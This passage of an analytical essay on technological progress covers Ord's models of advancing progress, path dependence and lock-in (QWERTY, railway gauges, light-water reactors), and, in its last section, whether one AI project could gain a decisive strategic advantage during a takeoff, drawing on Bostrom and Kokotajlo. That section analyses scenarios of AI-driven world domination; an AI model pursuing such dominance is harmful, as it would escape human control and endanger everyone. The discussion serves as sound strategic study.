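Let v(t) be the value per year t years from now, and let T be the number of years humanity has left. An advancement of d years replaces v(t) with v(t + d). To find what this is worth, Ord extends the original curve slightly beyond T, as if humanity had carried on, and cuts it into three pieces:

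- A is the area under the first d years.
- B is the area from then until T.
- C is the area under the d years just after T.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, humanity skips A. If the end still comes on the same date, there is time to fit in C, so the future is worth B + C and the change is C − A. As long as value changes slowly near the present and near the end, each of these pieces is close to a rectangle d years wide:

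change in value ≈ (v(T) − v(0)) × d

If the end comes d years earlier as well, humanity skips A and never reaches C. The future is worth only B:

change in value ≈ −v(0) × d

Suppose the value of each year rises steadily from 1 now to 10 at the end. Advancing everything by one year adds about 9 if the end date is fixed, because humanity swaps a year at 1 for a year at 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, advancing everything loses about 1, the value of a year at today's level.

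The loss occurs even though people are better off in every year until the new end date. Those improvements add up to about 9, but the final year, worth 10, is lost, so the net change is −1. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

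Humanity might end at a fixed time, for example through the death of the sun or an asteroid impact. Faster progress would bring the end forward if humanity destroyed itself with a technology soon after discovering it, or used up some essential resource. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he denies that he is arguing against progress. He says we can't tell from histories of rising living standards whether faster progress is good, because they contain no evidence about how humanity will end.

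His two formulas can be combined to find how likely a fixed end must be for an advancement to be worthwhile. If the end is fixed with probability p and otherwise moves by the full year, the expected change is p × v(T) − v(0). The advancement is then worthwhile if p is greater than v(0)/v(T), which is 10% in the example. Someone who expects the distant future to be much better than the present therefore needs only a small chance of a fixed end to favour speed.

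The table applies all four changes to a curve that rises in a straight line from 1 to 10, first over 100 years and then over 1,000.

| Change | Effect if humanity lasts 100 years | Effect if humanity lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, fixed end | +9 | +9 |
| Advancement of one year, moving end | −1 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, fixed end | +4.5 | +45 |
| Speed-up of 1%, moving end | −5.4 | −54 |
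| Gain of 0.1 a year | +10 | +100 |
| Enhancement of 1% | +5.5 | +55 |

An advancement, which moves all progress earlier, lasts as long as humanity does. But its value depends on how well humanity is doing at the start and end of that time, not on how long humanity lasts. This is Ord's main reason for ranking it below reducing the risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise spend a million years at a high and fairly steady level, advancing everything by one year is worth about as much as making survival one-millionth more likely. Ord thinks making survival that much more likely is much easier, since advancing everything by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive makes in a year.

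### What an earlier arrival is still worth

Christiano's argument and Ord's formula are consistent about plateaus. Suppose value climbs from 1 to 10 over a century and then stays at 10 for a million years. People on the plateau gain nothing from an earlier start, as Christiano says. Ord's formula still gives a gain of 9 if the end is fixed, but all of it goes to people who live during the climb. A plateau therefore limits what an advancement is worth without reducing it to nothing. An advancement would be worth much more if value instead grew by 2% a year right up to the end. Moving progress one year earlier would then make every later year 2% better, just as an enhancement would. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially over such long periods.

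People alive during the climb include everyone alive now, and some of them can't wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could find cures for ageing and disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. With it they would have about 1,400, which is what life expectancy would be if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

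(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure is of limited use because it compares launching now with never launching. It also assumes a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom's later models allow for a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A rough calculation shows why. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the people now living die each year. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, waiting a year would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

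Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of these models. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complained that the analysis assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people might be one part of a more complicated moral view, and did not claim that it was correct by itself. Christiano and Beckstead could accept that earlier progress is good for people alive today. They disagree with Bostrom's calculation only if someone uses it to decide what is best for the whole future.

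Another argument for speed does count future generations. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, argues that most of the value probably lies in futures with a fixed end, where civilisation lasts until some outside event stops it. Such a civilisation has had time to spread and improve, whereas one that destroys itself was probably still confined to one planet and badly governed. The post concludes that if the two kinds of future are equally likely, people should accelerate, because that works best in the more valuable kind.

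Ord's formula supports part of this. A higher level of value at the end makes an advancement more valuable, but the extra length of those futures does not. The post also allows for unequal odds. In its example, self-destruction is 15 times as likely as a fixed end, which puts the chance of a fixed end at about 6%. An advancement would then do harm on average if final years were ten times as good as present ones, but good if they were a hundred times as good. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds or of how much better final years would be. Faster progress may also make self-destruction more likely, as the post concedes, in which case it does more than move all progress earlier.

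The effect on risk could easily outweigh the other effects in these calculations. Some dangers persist for as long as a certain situation lasts. Nuclear war could break out in any year in which hostile states have the weapons and no reliable way of keeping the peace, so getting through that period faster leaves fewer years in which it could happen. Other dangers come once, when somebody discovers a particular technology, and people face them whether the discovery is early or late. To illustrate the first kind, Beckstead supposes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If getting through the century in 99 years cut the chance of war by a hundredth, it would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. With an expected future of 10 billion years, that reduction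 is worth 100 years, far more than the one year of progress that produced it.

Beckstead made these numbers up, and he accepts that someone else could produce an equally good estimate with the opposite sign. He doubts only that the effects cancel out. If he is right, moving all progress earlier may matter a lot, but nobody knows whether it would help or harm.

### One technology relative to another

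Nobody can move everything forward together, though. Bell brought the telephone forward without advancing patent law, and a government that funds a laboratory speeds up whatever that laboratory studies. Ord stresses that his four changes are idealisations and that real attempts at progress would shift some areas more than others.

If every development in the 1870s had come five years earlier, including the telegraph business's troubles, Western Union would have faced the same pressure at the same stage and would probably have made the same deal with Bell's company. When earlier developments close a window of opportunity, moving all progress forward also moves the closing date. A development can shift from one side of that date to the other only if it moves by itself. Moving one technology earlier could therefore still matter, even if moving all progress earlier matters little.

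Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should take advantage of this unevenness by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, a policy called differential technological development. The policy can make sense even for someone who believes people will eventually develop every important capability, because it concerns only the order in which the capabilities arrive.

In an invented example, an engineered virus that somebody could use as a weapon becomes possible in year 10. A method of producing a vaccine against any new virus within weeks is ready in year 13. Each year in between, there is a 2% chance that somebody uses the virus.

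| Change | Virus possible | Vaccine method ready | Years exposed | Chance of an attack while exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Both a year earlier | Year 9 | Year 12 | 3 | 5.9% |
| Virus a year earlier | Year 9 | Year 13 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Vaccine method a year earlier | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Vaccine method four years earlier | Year 10 | Year 9 | 0 | 0% |

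Moving the dates of both the virus and the vaccine method by a year doesn't change the danger, because the gap between them stays the same. Moving only one of them changes the chance of an attack by about two percentage points. Delaying the virus by three years would close the gap, and so would developing the vaccine method three years sooner. If the attack killed much of the world's population, the effects would last long after both technologies became common. Changing one date would then have changed the outcome, even though someone would have developed both technologies anyway.

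The example is simpler than any real case. People have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine as well as know how to make one, and a state that expected its weapon to become useless in two years might be tempted to use it sooner. The order is also easier to change when the two dates are close together. Bostrom has discussed whether to promote brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, ahead of other forms of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book *Superintelligence*, lists expecting the two to arrive at about the same time as one of the conditions that favour promoting emulation first. If one were due fifty years before the other, speeding up the later one by a year or two would not reverse their order. It could still shorten the period of exposure, as in the table, and the same reasoning applies to whether AI safety work keeps pace with AI.

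It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. According to the longtermist blog post, advances in one field help others in ways that are difficult to predict, and the early nuclear physicists did not know their research would lead to weapons that could destroy cities. Work on the vaccine method might teach somebody how to build the virus. If advancing everything together would do harm but advancing some parts would do good, then advancing the other parts must be worse than advancing everything, and there may be a case for delaying them. Ord expects advocates of progress to dislike this conclusion.

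## The view that early choices fix a technology's form and control

When two designs do the same job, the one that reaches customers first may gain an advantage that the other never overcomes. This is some economic historians' main objection to the idea that choices only change when a technology arrives. They mostly accept that somebody would have built railways, typewriters and nuclear power stations at about the same time anyway. But they think early, often accidental choices determined what form these technologies took, and sometimes who controlled them, and that these effects lasted long after the reasons for the choices had gone.

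### Knowledge, invention and selection

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that contingency can affect technology at three levels. People may never acquire the knowledge of nature that a technique relies on. They may have that knowledge but not think of using it. When several techniques are available, they may choose between them for reasons that have little to do with performance.

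People can overlook a use for something they already have for centuries, as they did with anaesthesia. Chemists first made ether in 1540, and an anonymous note in a scientific journal mentioned its anaesthetic properties in 1818, but no surgeon operated with it until 1842. Three other people introduced anaesthetics over the next five years, a pattern that resembles an ordinary multiple discovery. But a missing piece of theory doesn't explain the delay, since doctors in the 1840s still had no idea how ether worked. Mokyr thinks surgeons could have had it a century earlier. This counts against the claim that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. The delay was terrible for patients, but it is still contingency of timing, because surgeons everywhere ended up using anaesthetics.

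The electric telegraph depended more on new knowledge. The successful version used electromagnetism, which the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted discovered when he saw an electric current move a compass needle. Without that discovery, inventors might have persisted with telegraphs that used the chemical effects of a current, which some were still trying to perfect in the 1840s. Without batteries, they would have had no electric telegraph. France already had a network of 530 semaphore stations, which could pass a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. Mokyr suggests that without the electric telegraph, an improved semaphore might have become the normal way to send messages, and nobody would have known that a better way was possible.

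People who list multiple discoveries take such earlier knowledge for granted, as Ogburn and Thomas did with the electric railway, whereas Mokyr asks how likely people were to acquire it. The chance of completing a chain of discoveries falls with each uncertain step. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all ten is only about 60%. Mokyr regards the West's industrial development as fairly likely from the standpoint of 1800 but improbable from that of 1400, and he doubts that anyone outside the West would ever have produced antibiotics or digital computers. He bases this doubt largely on a comparison with China, but China's separate development ended when Western science arrived, so nobody can say what another 500 years of it would have produced.

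Over a few years or decades, though, most of the relevant knowledge already exists, and Mokyr expects much less to change. He thinks that if history ran again with the same knowledge, techniques would differ in their details but not fundamentally. Had Western countries chosen airships over aeroplanes, their wealth and power would have been much the same. His view is fairly close to that of Kelly, who thought the light bulb was inevitable but its bamboo filament was not. The disagreement is mainly about how much a detail can matter. The choice between airships and aeroplanes would have mattered a great deal to an aircraft manufacturer.

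The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, argues for a similar view based on how many technologies people could have invented. Many inventions combine existing parts, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Inventors have explored only a small, haphazard selection of these. A few of their inventions get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract more money and attention.

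Clancy also gives reasons not to take this argument too far. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave far fewer worthwhile technologies to find. Different routes can lead to the same regularities in nature. And inventors can look ahead and compare options, which biological evolution can't do. He concludes that choices can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major types will probably appear eventually. The number of combinations is weak evidence by itself, since nobody knows how many of them would work. The claim that early leads grow is more useful, because it explains how an accident could have lasting effects.

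### How an early lead grows

Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Douglas Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that the engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers since then have thought a broader gauge would work better, but the builders of new lines nearly always matched the gauge of the lines they joined. Spain still has a different gauge from France, and changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion.

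The economic historian Paul David identified three conditions that make an arrangement persist like this: the parts have to fit each other, as wheels have to fit rails; each user benefits when others make the same choice; and the equipment or skills are expensive to replace. The second condition is a form of increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist Brian Arthur, who developed the theory alongside David, added that manufacturers learn from experience, so the technology that sells more tends to become cheaper or better.

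A simple model of this process uses an urn containing one red ball and one white. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour that comes up more likely to come up again. If R of the N balls are red, the chance of adding a red one is R/N, so the expected share of red after the next draw is

(R + R/N) / (N + 1) = R/N

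The expected share stays at its starting value of one half. The actual share fluctuates a lot at first and then settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely.

Adding one extra red ball at the start gives the urn two red balls and one white, which raises red's expected final share to two thirds. Adding it when there are 50 of each color raises that share only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

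| Balls in the urn before the extra red one | Red's expected final share | Chance that red ends up with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 66.7% | 75% |
| 10 red, 10 white | 52.4% | 59% |
| 50 red, 50 white | 50.5% | 54% |

In this model neither colour has to drive out the other, whereas in Arthur's own model of competing technologies one technology eventually gets every new customer. Suppose that half of all customers get 2 units more benefit from technology A, the other half get 2 units more from B, and every earlier sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At first each customer buys their favourite. But once A is more than 20 sales ahead, even the people who prefer B do better by choosing A, so everyone buys it from then on. If customers arrive in random order, one side gets that far ahead after 441 sales on average. Until then, one extra sale of A raises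 its chance of winning by about 2.4 percentage points, whether the sale comes early or late. After that, an extra sale makes no difference.

So the influence of a single choice fades gradually in the urn model and ends abruptly in Arthur's. In both, that influence depends on how far the competition has gone when the choice is made, not directly on the date.

### The narrow window for policy

David concluded in the 1980s that governments can influence a technology's direction at moderate cost only during a short period early in its spread. A small subsidy or government purchase during that period can have a lasting effect. Later, the same intervention achieves very little, and a government that wants a different result has to pay people to abandon equipment they already own.

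If a technology spreads fast, this window can close within a few years. If the number of balls in the urn doubles every year, it grows from two to a hundred in less than six years. Over that time, the effect of one extra ball on red's expected share falls from nearly 17 percentage points to half a point.

Governments have the most influence over competing designs when they know the least about them. Puffert notes that David worried that lock-in would happen before anybody knew how good the alternatives were. Later, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) wanted economists to ask whether "now" was the time for governments to intervene in a particular market, rather than where they should intervene in general. He also said that his approach usually leads to recommendations quite unlike the ones defenders of free markets fear. A government that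 can't yet tell which design is best has little reason to pick one, but it may have good reason to keep several in use for longer.

If a technology arrives two years early, the period in which people can shape it may also begin and end two years early, before engineers have compared the alternatives. Anyone who claims that only the timing changed must assume that people would have chosen the same design after two more years of research.

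### The argument about QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known and most disputed example of lock-in. In David's 1985 account, its designers arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that kind of typewriter soon went out of use. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices used. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small following, although experiments seemed to show that it was much better.

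The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They showed that the experiments were unreliable and argued that retraining typists would never have paid for itself. Ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%, though Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% from the design expert Donald Norman. Their argument about how QWERTY became dominant was weaker. They pointed out that typewriter companies could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over.

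Liebowitz and Margolis also objected more generally that if people are using an inferior technology, somebody can usually make money by getting them to switch. One of Arthur's examples shows how this could work. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but each sale adds 0.1 to the value of A and 0.3 to the value of B. Customers who arrive one at a time and consider only their own benefit will all choose A. A hundred of them would get a total of 1,495 units of benefit from A, compared with 1,885 from B. A company that owned B could prevent this by discounting it for the first 20 customers, at a total cost of about 63 units, after which B would be the better buy for later customers.

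This works in theory, but the company has to own B, survive the early losses and know that B will improve faster. Nobody owned a railway gauge in that sense, and in the 1830s nobody knew what kind of traffic the railways would carry fifty years later. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that people sometimes get stuck with a worse result because they could not have known better or changing would cost too much. They denied only that anyone had found a case of the more serious kind, in which people could have foreseen the problem and profitably fixed it.

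David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the skeptics had mistaken the point of the QWERTY example. He argued that to show the outcome depended on history, a historian needs to establish that several paths were open and that people would not soon have drifted back from one to another. Whatever decided between the paths must also have had little to do with the consequences that later seemed important. Neither condition requires the winner to be worse than the loser. David added that economic theory gives no reason to expect markets to pick the best technology when there are increasing returns, so anyone who thinks they did should have to prove it.

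He is right to separate the two questions. His argument about the burden of proof is less convincing, because even if we have no reason to presume that the best design won, that is not evidence that a worse one did. In *Paul David on Path Dependence*, Peter Klein (2007) found a later response to the critics weak and tentative. Klein noted that the critics had also disputed the facts of other popular examples, such as the victory of VHS over Betamax in home video.

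A more modest claim survives. Early events probably helped QWERTY to win, and people still use it, but its users may have lost very little as a result. A lasting difference need not be harmful or affect everyone equally. Liebowitz and Margolis produced good evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers, so viewers may have had no reason to regret that VHS won. But the companies behind VHS gained the market and Sony lost it. Puffert points out that arguments about efficiency leave out this division between winners and losers, which is often what people care about when they ask who controls a technology.

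Lock-in has sometimes caused large losses. British railways used small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although according to one estimate modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other companies owned many of the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had been replaced. The lock-in lasted for decades because nobody had authority over enough of the system to change it. After the Second World War, the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and they soon replaced the wagons.

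### Reactors designed for submarines

Civilian nuclear power is a better test than the keyboard, because the choice involved far more money and left much clearer traces. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows down neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant, which carries away the heat. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Ordinary water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium. Reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium.

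In the early 1950s, it was far from obvious that light-water reactors would prevail. Britain and France were developing gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators, and Canada was working on heavy-water designs. According to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

Unlike an electricity company, the US Navy wanted a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine, and it wanted one quickly. Enriched fuel was not a serious obstacle, because the wartime bomb programme had left the United States with enrichment plants. Under Captain Hyman Rickover, the Navy developed a reactor that kept its water under high pressure, and in January 1955 the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with one. The Navy also tried cooling a submarine's reactor with liquid sodium, but soon replaced it with a water-cooled model. The pressurised-water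 reactor was therefore a sensible choice for submarines, whatever its merits on land.

The American government also wanted a civilian power station early, because the Cold War had made it politically valuable to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology. Having a reactor soon mattered more than finding the most efficient one, and the naval reactor was the design closest to being ready. Rickover's organisation adapted it for the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the later dominance of light-water reactors largely to this early adoption and heavy development.

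Increasing returns then added to the light-water reactor's lead. Each reactor built gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it a safer choice for the next customer. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold several complete light-water stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the sales gave the design a lead that its competitors never overcame. Liebowitz and Margolis had expected early discounts to help the better technology win, but in this case the discounts went to light-water reactors, which were already ahead, because their manufacturers could afford them.

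France gave up its gas-cooled reactor design for light water in 1969. Much later, American electricity executives considering what might revive nuclear construction asked for simpler and safer reactors but rejected any radical departure from proven technology, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. By then, the proven technology was mostly light water. Pressurised-water reactors still dominate the industry, including the plants under construction.

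The political hurry to open the first American nuclear power station affected the form of nuclear power much more than whether people would have it. The Soviet Union was supplying a little nuclear electricity in 1954, and Britain opened a larger station in 1956, so the replacement time for a nuclear power station was very short. Without the hurry, the American station might have opened a few years later and used another design. This is a contingency of outcome, although the choice that produced it was mostly about speed.

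The role of haste is less certain. A more patient Navy would still have needed a compact reactor and would probably still have chosen water, giving American engineers the same early experience a few years later. The civilian programme had more freedom to choose a different design, since a power station doesn't need a compact reactor. Not every country followed the United States. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, and Britain went on building gas-cooled ones for decades.

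Cowan reports that people considered light water inferior, but that is also open to some doubt. There are sound engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better with as much development, but none of them ever received that much. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors went far over budget and took much longer to build than planned, which doesn't suggest that the world missed an easy alternative. Lock-in makes such comparisons difficult because the losing design never gets the experience that would show how good it could have become.

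### Who runs the machine

A choice between designs can also determine who controls the work. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble examined two ways of automating machine tools. With record-playback, a tape recorded the machine's movements while a skilled machinist made the first part, and the machine then repeated them from the tape. With numerical control, programmers used drawings to write the machine's instructions. Industry adopted numerical control, and Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control of production away from the machinists on the shop floor.

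Eric Schatzberg (2014), in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, defends this way of writing history because Noble didn't have to invent the alternative. General Electric had developed a prototype record-playback machine after the Second World War, which makes the counterfactual a constrained one, like the rejected design for the St. Louis bridge. But a prototype shows only that the machine was possible, and numerical control could cut complicated shapes that no machinist could have produced by hand. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the development of numerical control, wanted such shapes for aircraft. Some factories would probably have adopted numerical control however they felt about their machinists. For simpler work, record-playback might have left more of the control with the people who ran the machines, but neither choice would have much changed when automatic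 machine tools arrived.

Schatzberg found another neglected alternative in the aircraft industry. Metal replaced wood in most new high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s, but a few engineers kept working with wood and the new synthetic-resin glues. When aluminium ran short during the war, Britain built the wooden de Havilland Mosquito, one of the most successful combat aircraft of the period. Schatzberg argues that people had favoured metal partly because they associated it with progress, and that wood could have been much more widely used at least until the end of the war. This shows that performance alone didn't dictate the choice in the 1930s, but not that the choice still made a difference by 1960. Aircraft might have been much the same by then either way.

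### Where wartime research money went

Most of this evidence comes from single cases, and historians tend to write about cases where a choice seems to have mattered. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat looked for lasting effects across many technologies. They studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which the US government created to mobilise science for the Second World War, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). The office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and spent about $7.4 billion in today's money, more than doubling the government's previous research spending.

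Gross and Sampat used archival records to identify the contractors and their inventions, then matched these with patent records. They compared fields that had received a lot of wartime money with fields that had received little, before and after the war. They also compared American patenting with patenting abroad, and US counties with each other.

By 1970, patenting in the fields that the office had supported was more than 50% higher in the United States than in Britain and France. Differences within the country developed more slowly. In the counties and fields with the most wartime funding, patenting rose during the war, fell back to its earlier level, and then grew over a long period as universities, government-funded laboratories and private companies built up around the same places. In communications and electronics manufacturing, counties with twice as many patents from the wartime programme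 in the 1940s had 60% to 65% more employment in the 1970s.

The study is more persuasive because patenting in these counties fell after the war before it took off, which should not have happened if they had simply been on their way up already. But the office didn't distribute its contracts at random, and the later growth seems to have been concentrated in counties that were already patenting heavily in the same fields. Gross and Sampat conclude that the money strengthened existing centres and did not create them. In the urn model, an extra ball has its greatest effect when the urn is nearly empty, but these counties already had many patents when the money arrived.

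Later decisions also contributed. The US government went on paying for military research throughout the Cold War, and it often gave the work to laboratories that had proved themselves during the Second World War. It could have spent that money elsewhere, so contracts signed in the early 1940s can't explain the whole difference in 1970. Those contracts may have worked partly by giving some places the people and equipment to win later ones.

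## The view that a short lead can decide the result

A head start can matter even when no design becomes locked in and customers can switch freely. If a technology is improving fast enough, a rival only a few months behind has something much weaker, and the leader may be able to use that advantage before the rival catches up. Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for enough superiority to dominate the world.

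Bostrom's answer depends on how the usual lag between rivals compares with the length of the takeoff, his term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If rivals are usually months apart and the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far ahead. For a takeoff of intermediate length, he thinks either outcome is possible.

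The idea has since spread well beyond philosophy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. According to the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much writing on AI policy assumes something like this without naming it.

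### How far apart rivals have been

Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
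| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, but three of the six lags were four months or less and the other three were at least three years.

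The lags also depend on what counts as the same technology. Bostrom measured the 36-month lag for the fusion bomb to a later test than the Soviet one of 1953. He explains in a note that the 1953 bomb involved some fusion reactions, but the Soviet Union didn't test a true fusion bomb until 1955. Counting the earlier test would cut the lag to nine months. In human spaceflight, the one-month lag counts Alan Shepard's flight, which didn't orbit the Earth. John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, did so ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

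All six were races between two large and determined states, and the follower often had spies or published information to help it. Lags could be far longer when followers had little contact with the leader. European potters mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. Bostrom found fewer clear cases in mathematics and software, which are closer to AI because a follower doesn't need to build new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. This lag of a few years didn't arise in a race, since the academics didn't know about the British work.

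### What a lead is worth

Suppose that a technology's capability doubles every D months, and that the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. At any moment,

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

The table gives this ratio for three leads and four doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
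| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A 12-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every two years, but 4,096 times as capable if it doubles every month. These figures hold only if capability doubles steadily and the follower can't shorten the lag by copying. They also don't measure power. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that scores eight times as high on some measure may not make an army or a company eight times as strong.

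The ratio a leader needs depends on whom it has to beat. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. It would take just over 13 doublings, so the team would need a lead of just over 13 months if capability doubled every month, more than four years if it doubled every four months, and nearly 27 years if it doubled every 24 months. A large country would need far fewer doublings because it starts with far more resources.

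If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and a rival's stays the same as long as the rival remains the same number of months behind. The ratio grows only if doubling gets quicker as capability rises. Bostrom expects this to happen after what he calls the crossover, when AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its human developers and the rest of the world do. In one of his illustrative models, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. It then doubles within 7.5 months of the crossover and grows a thousandfold within just under 18 months. A rival following the same path six months behind has about four fifths of the leader's capability when the leader reaches the crossover, but only about an eighth of it 17 months later.

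This is why Bostrom thinks a takeoff need not be very fast to produce a single winner. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap grows once the first one starts down the other side.

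### Kokotajlo's argument and its revisions

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI advances gradually. Many people who expect gradual progress think it rules this out. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

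Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, for example, and he thinks Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If change becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead, and leads of that size are fairly common. The comparison with 1910 is rough, since the German army of 1939 needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 would have struggled to supply.

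Critics objected that one project could get so far ahead only by producing more new ideas than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published ideas and keeps some of its own secret. The project with the most secrets then has the most ideas to work with, even though the rest of the world produces far more in total. He didn't expect leaking and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster, because people would still be doing both. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would give one project a decisive advantage.

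One of his figures was too high. He wrote that a six-month lead in such a period would be like a 15- to 150-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, it would be like a lead of 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is well short of the 30 his argument depends on.

He later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA means "decisive strategic advantage". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a great deal. Published ideas have the same effect as the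 wind because they speed up the leader and the follower on the same day.

Under the doubling formula, a leader that is 12 months ahead while capability doubles every 24 months is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If public discoveries cut the doubling time to one month for both projects at once, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable, but its lead shrinks to about two weeks. If each project can speed up only by using its own AI, the follower enters the faster phase a year after the leader, which by then is 4,096 times as capable. Whether a short lead becomes decisive therefore depends more on whether the leader can keep the causes of faster progress to itself than on how fast progress becomes.

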